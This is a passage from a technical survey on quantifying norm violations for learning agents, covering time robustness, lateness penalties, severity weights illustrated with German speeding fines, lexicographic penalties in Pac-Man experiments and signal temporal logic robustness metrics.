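Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less, but they discount them because this keeps the total finite. One alternative is to minimize the average penalty per step over an endless run. But a violation that lasts only a finite time has no effect on that average, so the agent would not be penalized for it.

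### Shifting a trace in time

Time robustness measures how far a signal can move earlier or later before the verdict on a formula changes, rather than how long a violation lasts. Donzé and Maler proposed it in 2010 for signal temporal logic, which describes quantities that vary over time, such as speed. Its value is positive when the signal satisfies the formula and negative when the signal violates it. Robustness in space, which a later section covers, concerns changes in the quantity itself.

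In *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) focus on delays. A delay of d steps shifts the whole signal d steps later and fills the gap at the start with the signal's first value. Time robustness is the largest d for which the verdict stays the same at every delay from 0 to d, with a minus sign if the verdict is "violated".

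Suppose the robot must stay slow from step 0 to step 9, and its trace complies outside the steps listed here.

| Steps at which the robot speeds | Duration | Time robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 9 | 6 s | −5 |
| 4 | 1 s | −5 |
| 4, 6 and 8 | 3 s | −5 |
| 8 | 1 s | −1 |

In the first three rows, the earliest violation is at step 4. A delay of five steps moves it to step 9, which is still inside the period, and a delay of six moves it outside. The later violations have already left the period by then, so they don't affect the result. In the last row, a delay of two steps is enough to move every violation outside the period. Time robustness therefore depends here on when the first violation happens, not on total violating time.

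For a single deadline, time robustness is much closer to lateness. If a parcel is due by step 10 and arrives at step 13, the signal must move three steps earlier to change the verdict. The largest shift that leaves the verdict unchanged is two steps, so the version of the measure for earlier shifts gives −2. If the parcel arrives at step 7, it could arrive three steps later and still be on time, so the version for delays gives 3. A count or duration of violations would be zero for every punctual delivery, but time robustness also measures how much time was left before the deadline.

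Wang and colleagues trained a simulated warehouse robot to keep such a margin. The robot learned by trial and error, using an algorithm called Q-learning, whereas earlier methods needed a model of the system. At each step, its reward depended on whether its recent movements would still satisfy the relevant part of the task under every delay up to a chosen limit. The robot therefore had to remember its recent positions. On a grid of 36 squares, its table of learned values had more than 12,000 entries.

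In one task, the robot had to reach a storage area within a fixed time and stay there for at least two steps. It succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs, and in 96.3 per cent it would still have succeeded with a delay of up to two steps. In a harder task, it had to keep visiting two loading stations, each at least once every three steps. It succeeded in 64.8 per cent of runs, and in 55.0 per cent with a margin of one step.

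These results show that a learner can acquire the behaviour on small grids. They don't establish how much the special reward helped, because the researchers report no results for a robot trained without it. The researchers also calculated the effect of delays from the finished runs rather than introducing delays during the simulation. Later work on teaching norms, at least in the restraining-bolt papers of 2024 and 2025, counts violations and ignores time shifts.

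### After a missed deadline

Lateness is a sensible measure only if the agent's obligation continues after the deadline. In Governatori and colleagues' examples, this is true of an unpaid invoice but not of a wedding cake. Whether the obligation continues also affects what a learning agent does after missing the deadline.

Suppose a delivery robot has missed its step 10 deadline for delivering a parcel. It incurs a penalty of 20 at step 11, whatever it does next. It can still deliver the parcel at step 13, but the trip takes three steps, and it could have earned 2 points per step from other work. The run ends at step 30. The table gives the total loss from each choice, without discounting.

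| Rule after the deadline | Deliver at step 13 | Never deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Duty lapses | 20 + 6 = 26 | 20 |
| Duty persists, no charge for lateness | 20 + 6 = 26 | 20 |
| Duty persists, 1 point per step late | 20 + 3 + 6 = 29 | 20 + 20 = 40 |

When the duty lapses, the robot does better by keeping the parcel. Declaring that the duty persists doesn't change this if the penalty stays the same, because the robot responds only to rewards and penalties. If there is a penalty for lateness, the robot delivers the parcel and has a reason to do so as soon as possible.

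Restraining bolts treat every achievement obligation as if it lapsed at its deadline, because their automaton then returns to the "nothing owed" state. To penalize lateness, a designer can replace that reset with an "overdue" state, which the automaton leaves only when the robot delivers the parcel. The robot then receives a penalty of c·Δt for each step it spends in that state.

Discounting weakens this incentive. With γ = 0.9 and values counted from step 11, a robot that delivers the parcel loses a further 3 points per step for three steps, a discounted total of 8.13. A robot that never delivers loses a further 8.78, so the robot only slightly prefers to deliver. The discounted loss from never delivering cannot exceed 10, however long the run. If the other work were worth 3 points per step, the robot would lose 10.84 by delivering and would therefore abandon the parcel, although without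 discounting it would still deliver.

Another problem arises if the robot can end the run by returning to its dock at step 11, because it then loses only 1 point for lateness. The designer can remove the incentive to stop early by adding a penalty for any parcel still on board at the end. If there is no discounting and the robot loses no other work by stopping, that penalty must be above 8 points, because it would lose 9 points by delivering the parcel, through lateness and lost work.

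A penalty for lateness is a mistake when the duty lapses. If the parcel contains lunch for a meeting that ends at step 10, the penalty makes the robot give up 6 points of useful work to deliver the food to an empty room.

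## Weighting violations by severity

In the corridor example, the robot in trace B reaches twice the speed limit, yet no measure based on count or duration ranks that trace as the worst. Severity weights, which are multipliers that make some violations count more than others, can correct this. Designers use them between norms, so that hitting a person counts more than blocking a doorway, and within a norm, so that a grave violation counts more than a slight violation of the same norm. The penalties rᵢ in a restraining bolt are weights between norms, because each rᵢ stays the same however badly the agent breaks norm i.

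### Linear, squared and stepped penalties

To weight violations within a norm, a designer has to measure how grave each one is. For a speed limit the obvious measure is the excess, which is how far the speed lies above the limit at one moment:

e(t) = max(0, speed at time t − limit)

The designer then chooses a severity function f and assigns a penalty of f(e) to each second of the run. If f(e) = e, the total is the summed excess. If f(e) = e², large excesses count for much more relative to small ones. A stepped function assigns the same penalty to every excess within a band. The stepped function in this table uses invented numbers: 1 point per second for an excess of up to 0.25 m/s, 4 points for an excess above 0.25 m/s and up to 0.5 m/s, and 8 points for anything higher.

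| Trace | Excess | Time over the limit | Linear | Squared | Stepped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 m/s | 6 s | 1.2 | 0.24 | 6 |
| B | 1.0 m/s | 1 s | 1.0 | 1.00 | 8 |
| C | 0.3 m/s | 3 s | 0.9 | 0.27 | 12 |

The worst trace is A under the linear function, B under the squared function and C under the stepped function.

The linear total is the extra distance the robot covered by speeding, which was 1.2 metres in trace A. But the linear function gives the same total for five seconds at 0.2 m/s over the limit as for one second at 1.0 m/s over, and most pedestrians would mind the second case more. The squared function gives 0.2 and 1.0 for these two cases. However, it barely penalises slight violations. A robot could drive 0.1 m/s over the limit for 100 seconds and lose only as many points as in the single second of trace B. A designer who cares about habitual slight speeding could add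 a fixed penalty for every second over the limit.

The stepped result depends heavily on the choice of thresholds. Trace C comes out worst because its excess of 0.3 m/s is just above the first threshold. If the designer moved that threshold from 0.25 to 0.35 m/s, trace C's total would fall from 12 to 3, making it the mildest of the three.

Restraining bolts can produce a stepped function without any new mechanism. The designer writes three overlapping norms, which forbid the robot from exceeding the speed limit at all, by more than 0.25 m/s and by more than 0.5 m/s, with penalties of 1, 3 and 4 respectively. An excess of 0.3 m/s breaks the first two norms, for a total penalty of 4, while an excess of 1.0 m/s breaks all three, for a total of 8. The robot's labels must then record all three thresholds.

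### Speeding fines as a stepped function

German speeding penalties are a real-world example of a stepped function. Landkreis Verden's *Bußgeldkatalog*, a district authority's extract from the national list of fines, gives these penalties for cars in built-up areas. An August 2026 amendment to the national regulation may have changed the amounts.

| Excess | Fine | Points on the driver's record, and bans | Extra fine for 1 km/h above the band |
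|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 km/h | €30 | None | €20 |
| 11–15 km/h | €50 | None | €20 |
| 16–20 km/h | €70 | None | €45 |
| 21–25 km/h | €115 | 1 point | €65 |
| 26–30 km/h | €180 | 1 point, and a one-month ban for a repeat within a year | €80 |
| 31–40 km/h | €260 | 2 points and a one-month ban | €140 |
| 41–50 km/h | €400 | 2 points and a one-month ban | €160 |

A driver who is 16 km/h over the limit can speed up by 4 km/h without increasing the fine, but the next km/h adds €45 and a point. A driver who wants to go fast therefore does best at the top of a band. Suppose each extra km/h is worth a fixed sum to the driver, a camera catches every violation, and only the fine matters. If that sum is between €4 and €9, the driver does best at exactly 20 km/h over the limit. If it is below €3, the driver does best by keeping to the limit.

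Real drivers follow this pattern only weakly. In *Bunching on the Autobahn?*, Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2017) studied more than 150,000 speeding tickets from German motorways and 290,000 speed measurements from other roads. They found a modest surplus of drivers at or just below some of the thresholds, but no surplus at the highest ones. Drivers cannot aim precisely, because speedometers vary and the authorities deduct 3 per cent from the measured speed, and they have to guess how likely a camera is to catch them. Penalties did affect behaviour, though. After Germany raised its fines for driving more than 20 km/h over the limit in 2009, the researchers estimate that the share of vehicles above that threshold fell by a quarter.

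A learning agent in a simulator can control its speed precisely, and the designer can penalize every violation, so the agent would probably settle much closer to the thresholds than human drivers do. The flat bands also make learning harder. An agent driving 18 km/h over the limit gets the same penalty at 17 over, so it gets no signal that slower is better until it drops below 16.

The best argument for stepped penalties is that people can remember them. Traxler and colleagues compare the German scheme with a smooth penalty that matches the harm done. They estimate that the smooth penalty would be better only if its complexity led no more than 12 per cent of drivers to ignore it. This argument doesn't apply to a learning agent, which receives its penalty as a number at every time step and doesn't need to remember a schedule.

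### Where weights can come from

A designer who needs weights could start with the law, because legislators have already compared many violations. Germany's regulation on traffic fines, the *Bußgeldkatalog-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013), sets €10 for failing to signal and €80 for endangering a child or a frail person. Its standard rates for offences such as speeding assume negligence, and those above €55 double if the driver acted deliberately. For heavy vehicles in fog, the regulation combines the size, duration and number of violations. A driver who exceeds the limit by up to 15 km/h moves to a separate scale of penalties if the speeding lasts more than five minutes or happens more than twice in a journey.

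Copying these amounts would still produce a car that would endanger a child to avoid missing nine turn signals. A fine of €80 for endangering a child is tolerable in human law partly because a driver who injures someone also faces criminal charges and claims for damages, which the list of fines omits. The amounts also reflect imperfect enforcement. If one violation in a thousand leads to a fine, a fine of €115 costs 11.5 cents per violation on average, whereas a simulator penalizes every violation. Finally, the fines don't determine how many euros a point of task reward is worth.

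A designer could also base the weights on estimates of harm. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so the designer could penalize the energy above what the robot would have at the limit, which is proportional to v² − 1 when the limit is 1 m/s. The totals are 2.64 for trace A, 3.00 for trace B and 2.07 for trace C. Trace B is again the worst, but trace A is close behind it, whereas the squared excess puts A last. Collision energy is therefore a reason to square the speed, which is a different function from squaring the excess.

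Energy is only part of the harm, which also depends on whether a collision happens. Traxler and colleagues note that the extra accident risk from driving faster depends on the weather, the road, the traffic and the car. Harm estimates also help little with norms such as queuing, where violations injure nobody.

The designer could instead ask people which of two traces is worse. This works for norms of every kind, but the designer must still decide whose answers count. The pedestrian who fears trace B and the building manager who objects to trace A would need different functions. Even if everyone agreed on a ranking, it would not determine how large the penalties should be or how much task reward they are worth. People may also repeat the law as they remember it. In 2013, Traxler and colleagues asked roughly 1,000 people to state the fines for various speeds, and the answers were closer to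 the amounts from before 2009 than to those in force at the time.

### When the size of a penalty makes no difference

In one case the designer can ignore the overall scale. If compliance ranks strictly above the task, any negative penalty gives the same set of maximally compliant policies, as Neufeld proved in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*. Let V_p be a policy's expected discounted total of penalties when each non-compliant step costs p, where p is a negative number. If the designer replaces p with another negative number q, every term in the total changes by the same factor, so

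V_p = (p/q) · V_q

Since p and q are both negative, p/q is positive, so the policy with the highest total under q also has the highest total under p. For example, a policy with two expected violations scores higher than one with three whether p is −1 (−2 against −3) or −1,000 (−2,000 against −3,000).

The training method that ranks compliance first is effective whatever the size of the penalty. The paper claims this for its approach as a whole, but it isn't true of the other method, which multiplies the expected penalties by a weight w before adding them to the expected task reward. That method depends on the product of w and the penalty p, so a penalty of −1 with a weight of 500 has the same effect as a penalty of −500 with a weight of 1. The designer still has to find a w large enough for the method to work. In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, both methods learned the same policy, so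 the weight was evidently large enough there. The agent ate 0.14 ghosts per game, compared with 0.85 for an agent without norms.

The theorem also covers only a change that multiplies every penalty by the same factor. Suppose the robot must speed on every available route and has to choose between driving as in trace A or trace B. It chooses B with the linear function and A with the squared function, even though compliance ranks strictly above the task in both cases. Similarly, if two norms conflict and the designer has given each its own penalty, the ratio of the penalties affects which norm the agent breaks.

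### Computing weights from a ranking

It is often easier to say which norm matters more than to say by how much. Neufeld and colleagues therefore introduced ordered normative restraining bolts in 2025. The designer supplies a ranking of the norms, and an algorithm computes penalties that enforce it as a lexicographic order, with the task in last place. The computation has three stages:

1. A procedure called convex hull value iteration finds every policy that is best for some combination of positive penalties.
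2. From these policies, the algorithm selects the one that comes first in the lexicographic order.
3. A linear program, which minimizes a sum subject to linear constraints, finds the smallest total penalty r₁ + … + r_N that makes the selected policy the best.

Let V(π) be the expected task reward of policy π, and let Nᵢ(π) be its expected discounted count of violations of norm i. For the selected policy π* and every other policy π on the list, the linear program requires

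V(π*) − Σ rᵢNᵢ(π*) ≥ V(π) − Σ rᵢNᵢ(π) + ε

where ε is a small positive margin.

For example, in an invented version of the merchant game, the duty to reach the market before sunset again ranks above the norm against danger.

| Policy | Market duty broken | Danger norm broken | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Cross one dangerous area | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Cross two dangerous areas | 0 | 2 | 80 |

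The lexicographic order selects crossing one area. Let r₁ be the penalty for the market duty and r₂ the penalty for the danger norm. Crossing one area beats crossing two if 50 − r₂ > 80 − 2r₂, so r₂ must be above 30. It beats staying at home if 50 − r₂ > 30 − r₁, so r₁ must be above r₂ − 20. For example, if r₁ is 12 and r₂ is 31, staying at home is worth 18 points, crossing one area 19, and crossing two 18.

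The higher-ranked norm has the smaller penalty here because the task reward already gives the merchant a reason to go to the market. In the real experiment, the algorithm likewise computed a smaller penalty for the market duty (15.5) than for the lower-ranked danger norm (57.5). The reason is probably the same, since the merchant earns points by selling its goods at the market. Ranking the norms by their computed penalties would therefore put them in the wrong order.

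The penalties are therefore also valid only for a particular task and map. In the invented example, if the merchant could earn 45 points near home instead of 30, a penalty of 12 for the market duty would no longer get it to leave. Choosing the smallest sufficient penalties makes the result more fragile, because the selected policy wins by a narrow margin and a learner with slightly wrong estimates may prefer another one. A larger ε would make the result more robust.

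Changes to the norms are easier to handle. The agent learns a separate value estimate for each norm, so the designer can switch a norm off without retraining the agent. In one test, the merchant had to leave trees alone, with a penalty of 88.1 for taking wood. After 15 steps, it received permission to take wood if it had none. The permission had a weight of −88.1, which cancelled the penalty, and the merchant took wood once and then stopped. Such a change may require solving the linear program again, but not repeating the compute-intensive first stage.

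That first stage takes a lot of computation, because the list can contain up to |A|^|S| policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Four actions and ten states already give about a million policies, and the automata that track the norms multiply the number of states. For the two norms on the merchant's small map, the computation took about two and a half hours and needed up to 256 GB of memory.

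### Strict priority and the parked car

Even with unlimited memory, a lexicographic order may be the wrong thing to enforce. For example, the self-driving car that Neufeld and colleagues described in 2026 would never leave the garage under such an order.

Suppose a trip is worth 10 points and carries a one-in-a-million risk of a collision. With a weighted sum, the car drives if the expected penalty, r/1,000,000, is less than 10, so it drives whenever the collision penalty r is below 10 million. To reproduce the strict ranking, a designer would need a penalty above 10 million for this trip and a larger one for safer trips of equal value. If the risk were one in a billion, the penalty would have to be above 10 billion.

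A defender of strict priority could reply that the ranking should ignore negligible risks. Neufeld's 2022 paper already contains a tool for this, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. Before comparing two actions, it replaces each action's expected penalty total Q with min(Q, C), where C is a threshold. Neufeld sets C to zero, which gives strict priority. If collisions cost 1 point each and C is −0.00001, the trip and the garage both score −0.00001. The tie is broken by task reward, so the car drives.

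The threshold has the same drawback as a speeding band. The car would accept a risk of nine in a million instead of one in a million to save a second, because both are within the allowance. A small penalty for risk within the allowance would correct this, but the designer would have to choose its size.

Rulebooks, which Censi and co-authors proposed for self-driving cars in 2019, rank rules in a partial order, so a designer can put avoiding collisions above staying in lane without having to rank every other pair of rules. This avoids an arbitrary ranking when nobody knows which of two rules matters more. However, some pairs of trajectories then have no ranking, and a learner that maximizes a single number still needs some way to choose between them. If avoiding collisions is still strictly at the top, the learner will also still keep the car in the garage, because driving always carries some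 risk of a collision.

### Searching for weights in Pac-Man

In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues search for penalties by trial and error instead of computing them. They train agents with many different penalties, score the resulting behaviour and keep the penalties that led to the best score.

The Pac-Man maze measures 5 by 18 squares and contains 55 food pellets worth 10 points each. The agent earns 500 points for clearing the maze, and loses 500 for being eaten and 1 for each step. Eating either of the two power pellets makes both ghosts edible for a while. The norm against eating ghosts conflicts with the duty to eat one before the score reaches 100, and the researchers gave the duty higher priority.

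The researchers ran 100 trials for each set of norms. In each trial, a search algorithm used the results of earlier trials to choose a penalty between 50 and 5,000 for each norm. They trained five policies with those penalties, tested each policy in 1,000 games, and averaged the results. For the ghost ban alone, the search selected a penalty of 1,637, about eight times what a ghost is worth. With both norms in force, a high penalty for eating ghosts could make Pac-Man fail the early-ghost duty more often, and high penalties for either norm lowered the score.

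The formula for scoring a policy is

ζ = E[G / r_max] + Σ b^w(i) · E[fᵢ]

G is the return from the game and r_max is the highest return possible. For each norm i, fᵢ is the share of possible violations that the agent avoided, so it is 1 for perfect compliance and 0 for the worst possible behaviour. The exponent w(i) is the norm's rank. More important norms have higher ranks, and two norms may share a rank. The researchers used b = 10, which gives the game return a weight of 1, the ghost ban 10 and the early-ghost duty 100. A large enough b reproduces a strict ranking, while a smaller one lets a big improvement on a lower-ranked norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher-ranked one.

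The researchers tested the selected penalties with two learning algorithms. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the value of each action, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. The table gives averages over 20 trained policies, each tested for 10,000 games.

| Algorithm and norms | Early-ghost duty broken | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
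| DQN, no norms | 65% of games | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| PPO, no norms | 73% of games | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| DQN, both norms | 41% of games | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| PPO, both norms | 4% of games | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |

PPO came close to the best available compromise. It usually ate one ghost, as the early-ghost duty requires, and then left the others alone. It ate more than one ghost in 5.6 per cent of games.

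DQN did much worse than its violation rates suggest. It broke the early-ghost duty in 41 per cent of games and ate a ghost in at most 9 per cent. So in at least half of its games, Pac-Man neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline, which is possible only if the score never reached 100. These games look compliant because the deadline never arrived. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to DQN, though, because the researchers selected the penalties using PPO.

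To study the effect of b, the researchers used a variant in which Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. They used the search results to work out which penalties would have scored best for each value of b. As b increased, violations of the early-ghost duty fell only slightly, while Pac-Man ate considerably more orange ghosts. Its score also rose, because those ghosts are worth points.

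The formula explains this pattern. Pac-Man can eat an orange ghost at most twice per game. With b = 10, reducing violations of the early-ghost duty by one percentage point offsets eating 0.2 more orange ghosts per game. With b = 61, near the highest value at which the selected penalties changed, the same reduction offsets eating 1.2 more.

Searching takes far less memory than computing the weights, but a lot of processor time. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single processor core. At that rate, the 500 policies for the two conflicting norms required about 2,500 core-hours. The results are also noisy. In the blue-ghost variant, the researchers tested a second set of penalties with DQN. Violations of the early-ghost duty fell from 17 to 8 per cent of games, and orange ghosts eaten fell from 0.21 to 0.05 per game, with a loss of about 40 points. Compliance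 with both norms improved so much that the first set was probably not the best available, even by the researchers' own formula.

The designer still has to choose b, although b is easier to discuss than a raw penalty because it compares rates of violation directly. A value that suits Pac-Man could be disastrous elsewhere. Suppose the self-driving car has a single norm, against collisions, with rank 1, and a completed trip earns the full task reward. If the risk of a collision is p, driving scores 1 + b(1 − p) and staying in the garage scores b, so driving scores higher whenever p is below 1/b. With b = 10, driving would score higher even with a 9 per cent chance of a collision. To rule out trips with a risk above one in a million, the designer would have to set b to a million.

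## Signal temporal logic robustness as a measure of violation

An LTLf formula contains only the label "slow", so it cannot register the size of a breach. Signal temporal logic, or STL, puts the measured quantity into the formula itself. Maler and Nickovic introduced it in 2004 for monitoring signals such as speed. Its basic statements, called predicates, are inequalities such as v ≤ 1, where v is the speed. Its temporal operators carry limits in real time:

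- □[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- ◇[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at some moment from t + a to t + b.

Suppose each corridor trace has ten speed readings, one per second from 0 to 9 seconds. The speed norm is then □[0,9] (v ≤ 1). A duty to bring a parcel within half a metre of a door in the next 30 seconds is ◇[0,30] (d ≤ 0.5), where d is the robot's distance from the door.

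### How to compute robustness

Robustness in space, usually just called robustness, is positive for compliance and negative for violation, like time robustness. Donzé and Maler's standard definition starts with the margin of each predicate and works outwards through the formula.

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f ≥ c | f(t) − c |
| f ≤ c | c − f(t) |
| ¬φ | The robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
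| φ ∧ ψ | The lower of the two robustness values |
| φ ∨ ψ | The higher of the two |
| □[a,b] φ | The lowest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |
| ◇[a,b] φ | The highest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |

For the speed norm, the margin at each moment is 1 − v, and the robustness of the trace is the lowest of the ten margins. Trace A scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, trace B scores 1 − 2.0 = −1.0, and trace C scores 1 − 1.3 = −0.3. Trace B is the worst, followed by C and then A, the same order as their top speeds.

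Robustness measures how much error in the trace the verdict can tolerate. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) explain it in terms of disturbances in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. If a trace has a robustness of −0.2, no disturbance that changes the speed by less than 0.2 m/s at each moment can make it comply. A speedometer that reads 0.2 m/s too high could therefore account for the violation in trace A, but not the one in trace B. This is useful to an engineer who distrusts a sensor. But robustness does not measure how much wrong the robot did, and most of the difficulties below arise when a designer uses it for that purpose.

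### What the minimum hides

Because "always" takes the lowest margin, only the worst moment affects the score. A robot that drives at 1.2 m/s has a robustness of −0.2 whether it does so for six seconds or for a whole shift, so a long, mild violation scores better than a short, severe one. If trace C had thirty episodes instead of three, its score would still be −0.3. Once a robot has reached 2.0 m/s, it can exceed the limit by any smaller amount for the rest of the run without lowering its score further. Similarly, under a yes-or-no verdict, further violations made no difference once the merchant had crossed one dangerous area.

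The minimum also makes improvement hard to detect. Suppose a learner has produced trace C and then keeps to 1 m/s in two of the three episodes. Its robustness is still −0.3, so the learner gets no signal that it has improved. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. Raising one margin in a conjunction has no effect on the overall robustness unless that margin alone was the lowest.

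The robustness of an "eventually" formula depends only on the best moment in its time window. Suppose one robot is still 1.5 m from the door after 30 seconds and delivers its parcel a second later. Its robustness for the parcel duty is −1.0. Another robot comes within 0.6 m of the door but never delivers, and it scores better, at −0.1. Time robustness would reflect the one-second delay, but robustness in space depends only on distances within the 30 seconds.

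### Metres against metres per second

When a formula joins norms about different quantities, the minimum compares numbers with different units. Suppose the robot must also stay at least 0.5 m from people. In trace D it drives at 1.5 m/s but keeps its distance. In trace E it keeps to the speed limit but passes 0.2 m from someone. The table gives each trace's robustness for the two norms together, on four scales.

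| Scale | Trace D | Trace E | Worse trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres per second and metres | −0.5 | −0.3 | D |
| Metres per second and centimetres | −0.5 | −30 | E |
| Both scaled to run from −1 to 1, for speeds of 0–2 m/s and distances of 0–10 m | −0.5 | −0.06 | D |
| The same, for distances of 0–1 m | −0.5 | −0.6 | E |

If the robot broke both norms in one run, the score in metres would depend only on the speeding, and the score in centimetres would depend only on the near miss.

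The third and fourth rows scale every signal to the range from −1 to 1, as *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) does in its measure. This removes the dependence on units, but the designer still has to choose each signal's range. If the designer sets the range by what the sensor can detect, fitting a different sensor could reverse the ranking of D and E. Choosing the ranges amounts to choosing severity weights between the norms, so the designer may as well choose those weights openly.

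*Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) describes a controller that had to balance a pole on a cart under the rule □(|x| < 0.1 ∧ |θ| < 12°), where x is the cart's distance from the centre of its track and θ is the angle of the pole. Even with the cart at the centre and the pole upright, the robustness is only 0.1, because the position margin is the smaller of the two. If θ is in degrees, the pole can lean by 11.9° before the score falls. If θ is in radians, in which 12° is about 0.21, it can lean by only about 6.3°. The task was easy enough that this did not matter, and the controller consistently kept the pole up for all 200 steps.

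Conditional norms have the same problem, though it is less obvious. The rule "when a person is within 5 m, drive at no more than 1 m/s" becomes □(p > 5 ∨ v ≤ 1), where p is the distance to the nearest person and v is the robot's speed. The robustness of an "or" is the higher of its two margins. If a robot drives at 2.0 m/s with someone 4.9 m away, the distance margin is −0.1 and the speed margin is −1.0, so the robustness is −0.1. The robot is driving at twice the limit but scores better than trace A did under the plain speed norm, because it would have complied if the person had been just over 10 cm farther away.

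### Paying for caution

Robustness keeps rising after the norm is satisfied. Under the speed norm, a robot at 0.9 m/s scores 0.1, one at 0.5 m/s scores 0.5, and a parked robot scores 1.0, the highest score possible. Adding robustness to the task reward therefore gives the robot an incentive to move more slowly than the norm requires.

Suppose the robot has to drive through a 12-metre corridor at a constant speed v and loses 1 point per second. The designer adds w times the robustness, so the total is

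−12/v + w(1 − v)

which is highest at v = √(12/w). The next table compares this with a reward that caps robustness at zero, w · min(0, 1 − v).

| Weight w | Best speed, full robustness | Best speed, capped at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 12 | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 48 | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |

Without the cap, the robot drives at the limit only if the weight is exactly 12. A lower weight makes it speed, and a higher one makes it drive below the limit. With the cap, any weight of 12 or more works, so the designer can overestimate the weight without making the robot drive too slowly.

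When robustness is averaged over runs, caution in one run can also offset violations in another. For this reason, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) does not maximize expected robustness. For example, a policy that scores 0.9 in six runs out of ten and −0.1 in the other four averages 0.5, more than a policy that scores 0.4 in every run and never breaks the norm. With robustness capped at 0, the averages are −0.04 and 0, so the second policy ranks higher.

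The cap has a drawback, because a robot that drives at exactly the limit will break the norm whenever its motors overshoot slightly. The designer can leave some room by setting the cap a little above zero. With a cap of 0.05, the corridor robot drives at 0.95 m/s for any weight above about 13.3. Varnai and Dimarogonas do something similar. Their method penalizes only negative robustness, and their experiment requires a margin of at least 0.05.

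### Averages and smooth minimums

Several researchers have replaced the minimum with a function that responds to more than the worst moment. One option is a smooth minimum,

−(1/β) ln Σ exp(−βρᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the margin at step i. As β grows, the result approaches the ordinary minimum.

Mehdipour and colleagues average instead. Their arithmetic-geometric mean robustness, or AGM, is half the scaled margin for a single predicate. If a trace violates an "always" formula over N steps, its score is

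η = (1/N) Σ min(ηᵢ, 0)

where ηᵢ is the score at step i. If the trace satisfies the formula, the score is a geometric mean, the N-th root of the product of all the (1 + ηᵢ), minus 1. The sign still shows whether the trace complies.

Varnai and Dimarogonas stay closer to the minimum. For a violated formula whose lowest margin is m, they define uᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m, which is 0 at the worst step and negative elsewhere. The score is

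m · Σ exp((1 + ν)uᵢ) / Σ exp(νuᵢ)

where a larger ν brings it nearer to m. The researchers used ν = 3. The following scores assume that the robot drives at exactly 1 m/s whenever it is not speeding, and that AGM scales speeds of 0–2 m/s.

| Trace | Robustness | Smooth minimum, β = 10 | AGM | Varnai and Dimarogonas, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | −0.39 | −0.060 | −0.196 |
| B | −1.0 | −1.00 | −0.050 | −0.804 |
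| C | −0.3 | −0.42 | −0.045 | −0.280 |

Only AGM changes the order, making trace A the worst. It ranks the three traces exactly as the summed excess does, because for a violated "always" norm it is the summed excess divided by a constant. That constant includes N, so if the norm covers the whole run, a robot that can prolong the run can bring the score of a violation closer to zero. Trace A would score −0.006 if the robot added ninety compliant seconds. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends this kind of average to continuous signals and proves that a positive score still implies compliance and a negative score a violation.

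AGM also changes the meaning of "eventually". The score for a satisfied ◇ formula is the average of the positive parts, so a robot that has to enter a room once scores five times as much if it stays for five steps instead of one. That might suit a guard, but a courier that stays longer than it needs to is wasting time.

With the smooth minimum, a negative score no longer always means a violation. With β = 10, a robot that drives at exactly the limit for all ten readings complies but scores −0.23.

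Varnai and Dimarogonas's metric does reflect partial progress. If the robot in trace C keeps to the limit in one of its three episodes, the score improves from −0.280 to −0.269. But the metric can also penalize an improvement. A robot that drives at 2.0 m/s in one second and 1.5 m/s in the next scores −0.93 over those two seconds. If it had driven at exactly the limit in the second of them, it would have scored −0.97, so the trace with one violation ranks below the trace with two. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that any metric with their six desired properties must sometimes fall when a margin rises. The properties include a correct sign, sensitivity to each margin when all are equal, and independence of the overall scale. This behavior may be acceptable in a tool that helps a learner search, but it is hard to defend in a measure of violation.

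The metrics were tested on a simulated robot that had to visit two nearby regions at least once every four seconds. For each metric, the learning algorithm ran 25 times at each of three levels of guidance from a controller that nudged the robot towards the right region at the right time.

| Metric | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | 84% | 100% | 100% |
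| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of runs that found a feasible solution. When the new metric succeeded, it found a solution 20 to 25 per cent sooner than standard robustness, but without guidance it succeeded less often. The researchers suspect that AGM did badly because its score jumps. With margins of 0.5 and 0.001, for instance, the geometric mean gives about 0.23, but if the second margin slips to −0.001, the score drops to −0.0005. These results come from a single task, so they are weak evidence of which metric is best in general. They do suggest that shadowing hinders learning less than one might expect.

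### Paying a learner step by step

Varnai and Dimarogonas could try any metric because their algorithm scores complete trajectories. Kapoor and colleagues scored predicted trajectories. Their controller used a learned model to predict the outcome of many action sequences, picked the sequence with the highest robustness, carried out its first action and planned again. It therefore ranked trajectories by robustness, but only as far ahead as it could predict, which was ten steps for the cart and pole.

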